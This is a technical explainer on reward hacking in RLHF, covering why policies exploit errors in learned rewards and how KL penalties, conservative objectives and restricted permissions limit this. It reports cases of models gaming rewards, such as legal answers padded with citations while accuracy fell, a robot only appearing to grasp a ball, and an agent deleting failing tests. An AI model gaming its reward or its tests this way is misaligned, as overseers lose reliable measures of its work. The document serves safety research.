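# Limiting the exploitation of uncertain learned rewards: KL constraints, conservative objectives and restricted permissions

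## Why does optimising a learned reward favour its errors?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its behaviour and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. In a board game, the score comes from the rules, but no rule can score how helpful an answer is or how well a piece of software is maintained. Developers therefore train a second model to predict the judgements of humans or another AI system, and use its predictions as scores. The model trained on these scores is the *policy*, which gives each possible action or response a probability. The predicted score is the *learned reward* (or proxy reward). It stands in for the *true reward*, the standard that the developers care about and usually cannot observe.

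A learned reward is wrong in places, and training can raise the score by making responses it overrates more common. Developers limit this by keeping the policy close to an earlier model, lowering scores that are based on little evidence, or restricting the actions the policy can take. A more accurate reward model does not fully solve the problem on its own because of how the score is produced.

### From comparisons to a score

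The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), divides it into three stages. First, a pretrained language model learns to imitate responses that people wrote. Annotators then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, which is much easier than writing an ideal response. In one pair from the PRISM dataset, the prompt was a question about who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", but the annotator preferred another model's response, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source.

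The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into numbers. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of an annotator preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

A response has a 50% chance of being chosen over another with equal reward, a 73% chance if its reward is higher by 1, and a 95% chance if it is higher by 3. Fitting the reward model means finding the function $r$ under which the recorded choices are most probable. In practice, engineers take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train it on the comparisons. Only differences between scores matter, since adding ten to every score would not change the predicted choices.

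In the last stage, the policy generates responses and the reward model scores them. An algorithm such as Proximal Policy Optimization, which restricts the size of each update, then makes the policy more likely to produce the responses that scored well. Best-of-n sampling is a simpler method that draws n responses and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. Both methods favour responses with high scores, including those that the reward model mistakenly scores too highly.

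Some error always remains in a learned reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, name insufficient data and human biases among the causes. Labels are also noisy even when annotators follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. When Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, generated 300,000 labels from that formula, 33.6% differed from those a noiseless judge would have given. The formula also assumes that all annotators share one set of preferences, and Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring disagreements among annotators can bias the fitted reward.

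Collecting more comparisons averages out noise in the labels but doesn't correct for annotators who consistently prefer the wrong thing. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) cites an earlier case in which a robot hand learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A reward model that predicted those labels perfectly would still have rewarded the hand for only appearing to grasp the ball.

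### Selecting on noise

The learned reward is the true reward plus an error, $\hat r = r + e$. If the error is unrelated to the true reward and is negative as often as positive, it cancels out over a random sample of responses. But optimisation favours responses with a high $\hat r$, which can come from a high true reward or a large positive error. Both are therefore more common among the top scorers than among responses in general.

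Gao and colleagues give the size of the effect when $r$ and $e$ are independent and normally distributed:

$$E[r \mid \hat r] = E[r] + \left(\hat r - E[r] - E[e]\right)\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{\mathrm{Var}(r)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

If the true reward and the error both have mean zero and variance 1, the fraction is one half. A response that scores 3 then has an expected true reward of 1.5 and an expected error of 1.5. On average, half of any apparent gain is error, no matter how strongly we select for high scores. If the error has a quarter of the variance of the true reward, a fifth of the gain is error.

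This is regression to the mean, and on its own it is fairly harmless. The fraction is always positive, so a higher score still means a higher true reward on average, though the increase is smaller than the score suggests. Gao and colleagues point out that noise of this kind therefore can't explain why the true reward in their experiments rose and later fell as optimisation went on. A large fixed reward model served as the true reward in those experiments. The stage at which the learned reward still climbs while the true reward drops is called *overoptimisation*.

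*Reward hacking* is the related term for behaviour that earns a high training reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. In the classic case, cited by Kwa and colleagues, an agent in a racing video game collected a high score but never finished the course. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), training made a model's legal answers longer, with more citations and legal jargon, but its accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 0.43. It got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected 4 earlier mistakes. Early in training, between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the training reward rose from -0.350 to -0.088 while accuracy on a test set of 84 examples fell from 0.500 to 0.333.

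### Where the data are thin

The formula above gives every response the same error variance, but real reward models don't have that property. *Reward uncertainty*, which is what the training data leave undetermined about the true reward, is small for responses like those the annotators compared and large for unfamiliar ones. *Coverage* is the usual term for how well the data represent the policy's behaviour. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may reward length itself, and a policy optimised against it will keep lengthening its answers well past the point where length helps.

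A small calculation shows how much unevenness in the errors matters. It assumes that the true reward has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for all responses. The error has a standard deviation of 0.2 for 99% of the initial policy's responses and 2 for the remaining 1%, which the data cover poorly. Errors average zero in both groups, and all the distributions are normal. The optimised policy draws only from responses that score above a cut-off, and a higher cut-off represents stronger optimisation.

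| Cut-off on the learned reward | Share from the poorly covered 1% | Mean learned reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 7% | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 2.5 | 16% | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 36% | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 89% | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| 5 | over 99% | 5.8 | 1.2 |

The true reward peaks when the cut-off is between 2.5 and 3, then falls by about half as the cut-off rises further, while the learned reward keeps rising. Bell-shaped noise is therefore enough to cause overoptimisation, provided that it is larger in some regions than in others. Heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are more frequent, can make it worse. A response that scores exactly 4 has an expected true reward of about 3.85 if it is well covered and 0.8 if it is poorly covered. The two can't be told apart by score alone, and poorly covered responses make up nine-tenths of those scoring above 4, because true rewards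 that high are very rare, while errors that large are not rare in the poorly covered region.

Weak optimisation would reveal little of this, because the poorly covered responses have the same average score as the others and their wide spread shows only under strong optimisation. *CriticHack* (2026) describes the same difference for robots trained on the scores of a visual reward model. Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more frequent exactly when its mean score exceeds the overall mean. Under strong optimisation, the result depends on how much of the top of the score range each outcome occupies. Successes and one type of failure, in which the robot handled the wrong object, both became more frequent at first, so the rising success rate looked like an unqualified improvement. In one setting, the wrong-object executions had the highest scores, so strong optimisation shifts probability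 from successes to those failures and task success falls. The case is useful because a robot's execution is a sequence of many actions, whereas most work on reward models considers only a single response to a prompt.

### Low average error, poor policy

The reward model in the calculation is very good by the usual tests. Over the initial policy's responses, its scores correlate with the true reward at 0.96, and it would rank about 93% of random pairs correctly. Both figures are averages over the initial policy's behaviour, so a region containing 1% of that behaviour has little effect on them. An error of size 10 on one response in ten thousand adds only 0.01 to the mean squared error, but a policy that produces only that response has an average error of 10.

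Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that a learned reward can be accurate on the pairs annotators compared and still produce a poor policy. They studied rewards that are linear in known features of the response. As the number of comparisons $n$ grows, the average squared error in the predicted reward difference across the compared pairs converges to zero. But in some cases with only four possible actions, the policy that picks the action with the highest learned reward has an expected *regret* (its shortfall in true reward against the best policy) of at least 0.1 for every $n$ above 1.

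The two halves of the result are compatible because they weight mistakes differently. The error measure weights each mistake by how often the comparison appears in the data, so mistakes about rarely compared actions barely affect it. The policy takes the action with the highest estimated reward, so a mistake in that estimate has its full effect however rarely the action was compared. Rarely compared actions have the most erratic estimates, so they are over-represented among the highest. Liu and colleagues add that, as training proceeds, the policy produces responses that were rare or absent when annotators made their comparisons, and accuracy on the old distribution does not guarantee accuracy on the new one.

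Accuracy tests are still useful. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, strongly predicted how well the models did in best-of-n sampling. In full RLHF, the outcome also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same model family. A benchmark can rank reward models correctly most of the time even if a theorem shows that things can go wrong with some datasets.

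Not every error does damage. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes Proximal Policy Optimization. In these methods, the push that a response gets from its own score is proportional to its current probability, so a badly overrated response that the initial policy almost never produces has almost no influence. Some errors even help. For example, an undeservedly low score on a mediocre but common response stops the policy from settling on it. Ranking accuracy counts all these mistakes equally, so Shang and colleagues built alternative metrics that weight mistakes by the harm they do. These typically correlated better with the results of RLHF, though sometimes still only weakly.

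This is less reassuring when optimisation is stronger. The guarantee about improbable responses holds for a fixed length of training, and the longer the training, the less probable a response must initially be for the guarantee to cover it, with the threshold shrinking exponentially. The proofs also assume a simple class of policy and a single prompt. In the worked example, about one response in 2,400 scores above 4. Such responses might never have much effect on a short training run, but a best-of-n sample of a few thousand will usually include one.

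The obvious remedy is more data, and it works slowly. Aouad and colleagues studied an idealised setting in which each response has its own independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. The data say nothing about a response that no annotator compared, so the best estimate for it is the average, and any gain has to come from responses that did appear in a comparison. With $M$ comparisons, and a fraction $p$ of all responses relevant to a given prompt, no policy can gain more than

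$$\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$$

over the average. Setting $p$ to 1, a thousand comparisons allow at most 3.9 standard deviations and a million allow 5.4. Real reward models generalise from one response to similar ones, so the exact numbers shouldn't be taken literally. The slow growth is the part that matters for anyone hoping to buy their way out with annotation.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study very capable agents whose rewards depend only on outcomes, including rewards fitted to people's choices between sequences of observations. They give conditions under which a safe reward would require an impractically large amount of information from its designer. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, because causing serious harm takes competence. They assume an agent that knows its environment and maximises the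 learned reward exactly, which no present system does, and they note that most recorded reward hacking has been benign. Still, their argument gives a reason to limit an agent's capabilities as well as to improve its reward.

### What the three measures change

KL regularisation limits how far the policy moves by penalising divergence from a *reference policy*, usually the model before reinforcement learning. It does not correct the errors in the reward. For the policies in the table above, a limit of about 5 nats (the unit of this divergence) would stop selection close to its best point, whereas a cut-off of 4 corresponds to nearly 8 nats.

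Conservative objectives lower a response's score according to how uncertain that score is. If the developers knew the error's standard deviation for each response and subtracted it, a score of 4 would become 3.8 in the well-covered region and 2 in the poorly covered one. This would remove most of the undeserved advantage of responses in the poorly covered region. But the developers have to estimate the uncertainty with models trained on the same limited data as the reward model.

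Privilege gating limits which actions the policy can take. A reward model may give a very high score to deleting the tests that a program fails, but an agent without write access to the test files cannot delete them. Privilege gating does not correct the reward model's errors on the remaining actions.

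## What does a KL penalty do to a policy?

KL regularisation measures how far a policy has moved from its reference policy by the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback-Leibler). For a prompt $x$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference policy. The natural logarithm measures how much more probable the policy makes a response than the reference does, and the sum averages it over the policy's own responses. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. A policy that always gives a response to which the reference assigns 1% is at $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats.

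Training then maximises the expected learned reward minus the penalty:

$$J(\pi)=E_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much learned reward a policy must gain to make up for each nat of divergence.

### The optimum and a worked example

This objective has an exact solution. Putting both terms under one sum gives

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

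The denominator is almost a probability distribution. Dividing it by its total, $Z$, makes it one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes $J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, an identity that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also uses. Only the second term depends on the policy, and it is largest when the divergence from $\pi^*$ is zero, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Its probabilities are the reference probabilities multiplied by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ and rescaled to sum to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole trajectory instead of a single response.

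Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.69, 0.30 and 0.01, and their learned rewards are 1, 2 and 6. The rewards for A and B are correct, but C's true reward is 0.

| $\beta$ | A | B | C | KL (nats) | Mean learned reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference | 69% | 30% | 1% | 0 | 1.35 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 62% | 35% | 3% | 0.02 | 1.50 | 1.32 |
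| 2 | 53% | 38% | 9% | 0.16 | 1.84 | 1.29 |
| 1 | 23% | 27% | 50% | 1.66 | 3.75 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 1% | 99% | 4.48 | 5.94 | 0.02 |

With a strong penalty, the policy shifts a little towards B, the best response, and the true reward rises slightly. As the penalty weakens, C displaces both other responses.

The formula contains only the reference probability and the learned reward, so every share in the table would be the same if C's true reward were 6. The penalty therefore slows the exploit, but it would slow a real improvement just as much.

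The formula also shows how much protection rarity gives. A response $k$ times rarer than another under the reference becomes the more likely of the two under the policy when its learned reward is higher by more than $\beta\ln k$. C is 30 times rarer than B and scores 4 higher, so it becomes more likely than B once $\beta$ falls below about 1.18. A response a million times rarer than B would need to score $13.8\beta$ higher, only about four times the difference C needs. If all the learned rewards lay within a range of width $R$, no response's probability could grow by more than a factor of $e^{R/\beta}$. But an ordinary reward model can output any number, so there is no such limit unless the developers impose one.

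### The penalty as a Bayesian update

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the optimum $\pi^*$ as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference as the prior and $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ as the likelihood. In one of their examples, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With $\beta=1$, $\pi^*$ is then exactly the reference distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. A text with a 90% chance of being inoffensive has its weight multiplied by 0.9 before rescaling, and one with a 10% chance has its weight multiplied by 0.1. Halving $\beta$ squares these factors to 0.81 and 0.01, which is equivalent to updating on the same evidence twice. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise treats a strong penalty as a modest update on the reward.

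This reading explains why a penalty can be useful even with a perfect reward. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and argue that nobody would want a language model to produce only one text, even if it were the best one. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that maximising expected reward itself creates the pressure towards collapse and the KL term only opposes it, so preventing collapse depends on careful tuning of $\beta$.

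Korbak and colleagues also separate choosing a target distribution from approximating it. In the example above, the problem lies in the target. At $\beta=0.5$ a perfect optimiser gives C 99% of the probability, and a worse optimiser might do less damage. Bayes' rule gives a sound posterior only if the likelihood is sound, and here the likelihood uses C's score of 6 without adjusting for whether annotators ever compared anything like C. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian reading gives little guidance on settings such as $\beta$, and that it doesn't explain an earlier finding that expected reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence during RLHF.

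Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Policy Gradient*, offer another interpretation, from robot control. They split the penalised score into three parts:

$$\hat r+\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}-\beta\log\pi$$

The middle term rewards actions that the reference policy is likely to take, and the last term rewards randomness. If the reference is the best policy for an original task with a matching randomness bonus, its log-probabilities can replace that task's reward. Training with the KL penalty then optimises for both the original task and the new one.

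The condition often fails in practice. Wang and colleagues added a reward for moving sideways to a simulated four-legged robot's original task. Training with an ordinary KL penalty reduced the robot's reward on the original task from 4,581 to 369, and the total over both tasks fell from 4,875 to 4,019. Giving the two logarithms separate coefficients raised the total to 5,568, although the original-task reward was still only 1,341. On a one-legged hopping robot, both methods produced a lower total than the unchanged policy. Results varied a lot between training runs, but they show that penalizing changes in action probabilities does not necessarily preserve performance on the original task.

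### Penalty or budget

Developers can instead maximise the learned reward while keeping the KL divergence within a fixed *divergence budget*. When the limit binds, the solution has the same form as $\pi^*$, with whatever $\beta$ makes the divergence equal to the budget. In the example, a budget of 0.16 nats gives the same policy as $\beta=2$, and 1.66 nats gives the same policy as $\beta=1$.

A fixed penalty and a fixed budget stop being equivalent when the scores change. If the reward model had given C a 12 instead of a 6 and $\beta$ had stayed at 2, C's share would have risen from 9% to 67% and the divergence from 0.16 to about 2.5 nats. Under a budget of 0.16 nats, C's share could not exceed about 10%, however high its score. A budget therefore limits how far one gross error can move the policy, even an error large enough to overcome a fixed penalty. Neither method helps the developers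 decide how much movement is safe. A budget of 4.6 nats, for example, would let the policy choose C every time.

A common way to limit the KL divergence is to stop training once it reaches a threshold. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, adding an explicit penalty often changes little compared with early stopping.

### The direction of the divergence

KL divergence isn't symmetric. The penalty above uses the *reverse* KL divergence, which averages over the policy's responses and is large when the policy often gives responses that the reference rarely gives. The *forward* KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, averages over the reference's responses and is large when the policy stops giving responses that the reference often gives.

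Reverse and forward KL differ most for a response to which the reference gives zero probability. Under reverse KL, the penalty is infinite if the policy gives that response any probability. The closed-form solution also gives it zero probability, because it multiplies the reference probability by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$. Under forward KL, the response never enters the average, so moving probability to it raises the penalty only by taking probability from other responses. Only reverse KL therefore excludes an exploit that the reference would never produce.

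Exact zeros are unusual in language models, which normally give every token (a word or piece of a word) some small probability. In practice, the $\beta\ln k$ rule therefore applies instead of strict exclusion, and it affects good responses as well as bad ones. *SAGE* (2026) studies this problem in mathematical reasoning, where correct solutions that the reference rarely produces can stay suppressed because the update multiplies a very small number. A finite penalty also cannot ban any action that the reference allows. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that if the reference gives every action some probability, the optimal policy does too.

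Forward KL has a different optimum, which *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\lambda-\hat r(x,y)}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the number, larger than every reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the three-response example, C's probability at $\beta=2$ is 58% under forward KL and 9% under reverse KL. At $\beta=0.5$, it is 89% under forward KL and 99% under reverse KL. The same $\beta$ can therefore produce quite different policies depending on the direction of the KL penalty.

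The labels "mode-seeking" (settling on one kind of response) for reverse KL and "mass-covering" (spreading over many) for forward KL don't show which is safer. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that the optimum depends jointly on the reward, the reference, the type of penalty and its strength, and that weak penalties in either direction tend to concentrate probability. The evidence here on performance is narrow. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), reverse KL worked better when training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, probably because forward KL kept the model's answers too random.

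### Limits on each update

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) contains another restriction that is easy to confuse with the KL penalty. Each round of training starts by sampling responses from the current policy, $\pi_t$. PPO then computes the ratio of each token's new probability to its probability under $\pi_t$, and *clipping* removes the incentive to push this ratio outside a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2. Older methods impose a *trust region*, an explicit limit on the divergence from $\pi_t$. Both are used because a gradient estimated from one batch of samples is reliable only for small changes to the policy.

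These limits move with the policy. If each update raised C's probability by 20%, C would go from 1% to over 50% in 22 updates while staying within the limits each time. The KL penalty instead depends on how far the policy is from the fixed reference. Clipping makes training more stable, but the final policy can still exploit the reward.

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that the two restrictions increasingly conflict. The new policy has to stay close to both $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $\pi_t$, and as these drift apart, fewer policies are close to both. They replace the separate restrictions with a weighted pair of penalties:

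$$\beta\left[\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)\right]$$

This has the same optimum as a single penalty towards a blend of the two policies, proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\alpha}\,\pi_t^{1-\alpha}$. During training, the blend moves with the current policy towards higher-reward responses.

He and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 prompts from a helpfulness dataset, with another language model as judge. The judge preferred ordinary PPO's responses to the initial model's 81% of the time. This rose to 88% for PPO with the paired penalties, and to 90% when clipping was added. Against ordinary PPO, the two new versions won 59% and 60% of the time.

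Part of the change is a weaker long-run penalty. Once the policy stops moving, the penalty towards $\pi_t$ has no further effect, leaving only a penalty towards the reference with coefficient $\alpha\beta$. In the three-response example with $\beta=2$ and $\alpha=0.5$, C's share would be 9% after one fully optimised round and would then climb towards 50%. The weaker penalty can't fully explain the results, because He and colleagues also found higher rewards at the same divergence from the initial model. But a higher learned reward at a given divergence is not itself evidence of less exploitation, and the judge is another model with its own errors.

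### Resetting the reference

A more drastic option is to periodically replace the reference with the current policy. With a fixed reference, progress stalls once moving further would add at least as much penalty as reward. Resetting the reference brings the divergence back to zero, so the policy can move again.

If each stage of training reaches its optimum, the closed-form solution gives a policy after $m$ stages proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{m\hat r/\beta}$, where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original reference. The long-run limit therefore loosens with each stage, and four stages at $\beta=2$ end where a single stage at $\beta=0.5$ would. C's share is 9% after the first stage, 50% after the second and 99% after the fourth, although the divergence from the latest reference never looks alarming.

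Resetting the reference policy has helped in reasoning tasks. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites ProRL, a method that used resets to recover performance lost to a fixed reference while keeping long training runs stable. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) notes that regular resets can close the gap between training with and without a KL penalty. These tasks typically use a program to check the final answer, so a high reward usually does mean a correct answer. With a learned reward, if the policy has found an exploit, a reset also builds that exploit into the new reference, and the penalty then discourages the policy from abandoning it. Measuring divergence from the original model as well would at least show how far the policy has moved.

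### Estimating the divergence from samples

There are too many possible responses to sum over, so training code uses responses that the policy has just generated to estimate the divergence. Let $\delta=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)/\pi(y\mid x)$ for a sampled response. The simplest estimator, $k_1=-\log\delta$, is correct on average, but it is noisy and can be negative for individual samples, even though the true divergence is never negative.

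*Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) discusses an implementation that replaces negative values with zero, which reduces the noise but biases the estimate. In the three-response example at $\beta=2$, this would nearly double the average, from 0.16 to 0.30 nats. The estimator $k_3=\delta-1-\log\delta$ is never negative, and it is correct on average provided that the reference never produces a response that the policy can't. Its noise is also low when the two policies are close.

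A good estimate of the KL divergence doesn't guarantee a good training signal. The code can subtract the estimate from each response's reward as a fixed number, or add it to the loss and differentiate it. When the policy changes, the average estimate changes both because each sample's value changes and because the policy produces different samples. Differentiating the estimate captures only the change in values. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found several open-source projects and papers that mistakenly leave out the change in samples.

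| Estimator | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1=-\log\delta$ | correct gradient | zero on average |
| $k_2=\tfrac12(\log\delta)^2$ | wrong gradient | correct gradient |
| $k_3=\delta-1-\log\delta$ | wrong gradient | gradient of the forward KL |

The table assumes the samples come from the current policy and treats each response as a single action. Adding $k_1$ to the loss provides no penalty. The reference's probability doesn't depend on the parameters being trained, so it drops out of the gradient, and the rest of the gradient averages to zero because the policy's probabilities always sum to one. When Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way, its training curves were almost indistinguishable from those of a run without a penalty. Shah and colleagues sometimes saw instability instead, which is consistent with a term that adds only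 noise to the gradient.

Adding $k_3$ to the loss matters more because Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, does it by default. The correct update weights the pull on each response by $-\log\delta$, but this version uses $1-\delta$. The two weights are nearly equal while the policy is close to the reference. If C has gone from 1% to 50%, the correct weight is 3.9 but the $k_3$ weight is 0.98, and it never exceeds 1 however much the policy overproduces a response. If the policy has instead made a response 100 times rarer than it was under the reference, the correct weight is $-4.6$ but the $k_3$ weight is $-99$, which can cause very large updates.

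The pull toward the reference policy is therefore weak where an exploit has become common. This update follows the gradient of the forward KL, so in the three-response example with $\beta=2$, it has the forward KL's optimum, which gives C a probability of 58% instead of the intended 9%. A reported value of $\beta$ is hard to interpret without knowing which KL estimator was used and where it was placed.

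The choice affects ordinary performance too. Shah and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Subtracting $k_3$ from the reward made training collapse, at least partly, at every penalty strength they tried. Training was stable when they subtracted $k_1$ from the reward or added $k_3$ to the loss, but $k_1$ gave better results. At $\beta=0.05$, its average relative advantage over $k_3$ in the loss was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions outside the training domain for the 7-billion-parameter model, and 16% and 4% for the 8-billion-parameter model. The reward in these experiments was a check of the final answer, so they did not test how well each implementation resists errors in a learned reward.

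Large training runs introduce two further complications. Tang and Munos point out that each choice of token in a response affects the divergence at later tokens, so code that treats every token separately gets only part of the gradient. Many systems also save time by training on responses from a slightly outdated policy, and these samples need reweighting by how probable they are under the current policy. Liu and colleagues say implementations usually omit this step for the KL term when it is in the loss. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) works out the weighting that each version of the penalty requires. Shah and colleagues found that when training on outdated samples was unstable without a penalty, subtracting $k_1$ from the reward or adding $k_3$ to the loss could stabilise it, even with imperfect gradients.

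## How much does a KL penalty help in experiments?

Keeping a policy near its reference is only worthwhile if it raises the true reward, and experimenters can only test this where they know the true reward. Gao and colleagues built such a setting in 2022 by replacing human annotators with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. This *gold reward model* is correct by definition, so any gap between its scores and the learned reward's is an error in the learned reward.

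They sampled pairs of responses to everyday instructions and marked the one with the higher gold score as better, which gave them 100,000 comparisons. They set aside a tenth for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or PPO, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

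One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 samples, the answer with the highest learned reward was "A sponge", with a learned reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Among 100 samples, the top answer was a sentence about a tornado, with a learned reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of -0.34. Results on a single prompt are erratic, though, and among 30,000 samples the top answer was a definition of a pothole, with a gold reward of 0.55.

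### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Averages over many prompts followed much smoother curves. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and the gold reward starts at zero, the curves are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ take different values for each method. The first term is the initial gain and the second is the growing damage from errors. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at $d=a/2b$ and falls back to its starting level at $d=a/b$, which is four times the divergence. For reinforcement learning, the corresponding factor is $e^2$, or about 7.4.

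The divergence of best-of-n sampling has an exact formula. Provided that no samples tie, a response that outscores a fraction $u$ of the reference's responses becomes $n\,u^{n-1}$ times as likely. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected responses gives

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The KL divergence between best-of-$n$ sampling and the original policy is 1.4 nats for 10 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-$n$ curve using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

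PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL budget that suits one method may not suit the other. Surprisingly, policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same divergence.

### A penalty that acted like early stopping

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added penalties of various strengths, the gold reward at a given divergence did not measurably change. A stronger penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence. An unpenalised run had the same gold reward when it passed through that divergence.

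The penalty did raise the learned reward at a given divergence, so it widened the gap between the learned and gold rewards. He and colleagues' paired penalties also produced a higher learned reward, and they may have widened this gap too.

Improving the reward model did raise the gold reward. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, and more comparisons helped once there were about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size barely beat chance. Gao and colleagues also estimated the effect of collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the reward model during optimisation. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances $d$ add up, $k$ rounds of this raise the final gold reward by $b\,d\log k$.

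"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" warns that its result on the KL penalty could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and its experiments mostly used PPO's defaults. Even the runs without a KL penalty were partly constrained, because PPO limits each update and so slows the drift from the initial policy. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, for reasons the paper could not explain. The experiments are also weaker evidence because the gold model and the proxies are all language models, so they may share errors that a human would notice.

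### Training without a separate reward model

Direct alignment methods train the policy on the annotators' comparisons, without a separate reward model to exploit, so one might expect them to avoid overoptimisation. The best known, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), rearranges the closed-form optimum to express the reward in terms of the policy, as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant that is the same for every response to a prompt. It then adjusts the policy until this implied reward predicts the annotators' choices.

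*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of $\beta$. Models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters were trained to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with human ones. The win rate generally rose as the policy's KL divergence from the starting model increased, and then fell. The main exception was the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO, which showed little or no decline. When $\beta$ was low enough to let the policy move far from the starting model, the best policy often appeared after a quarter of one pass through the data.

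Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$ fitted them about as well as Gao and colleagues' curve, so the rise and fall in win rate is better established than its exact shape.

The loss in these methods depends only on the probabilities of responses in the dataset, not on what the policy currently generates, so probability can shift towards responses that appear in no comparison. The implied reward's accuracy in predicting preferences doesn't reveal the problem either, since it had no discernible relationship with the quality of the summaries among models of the same size.

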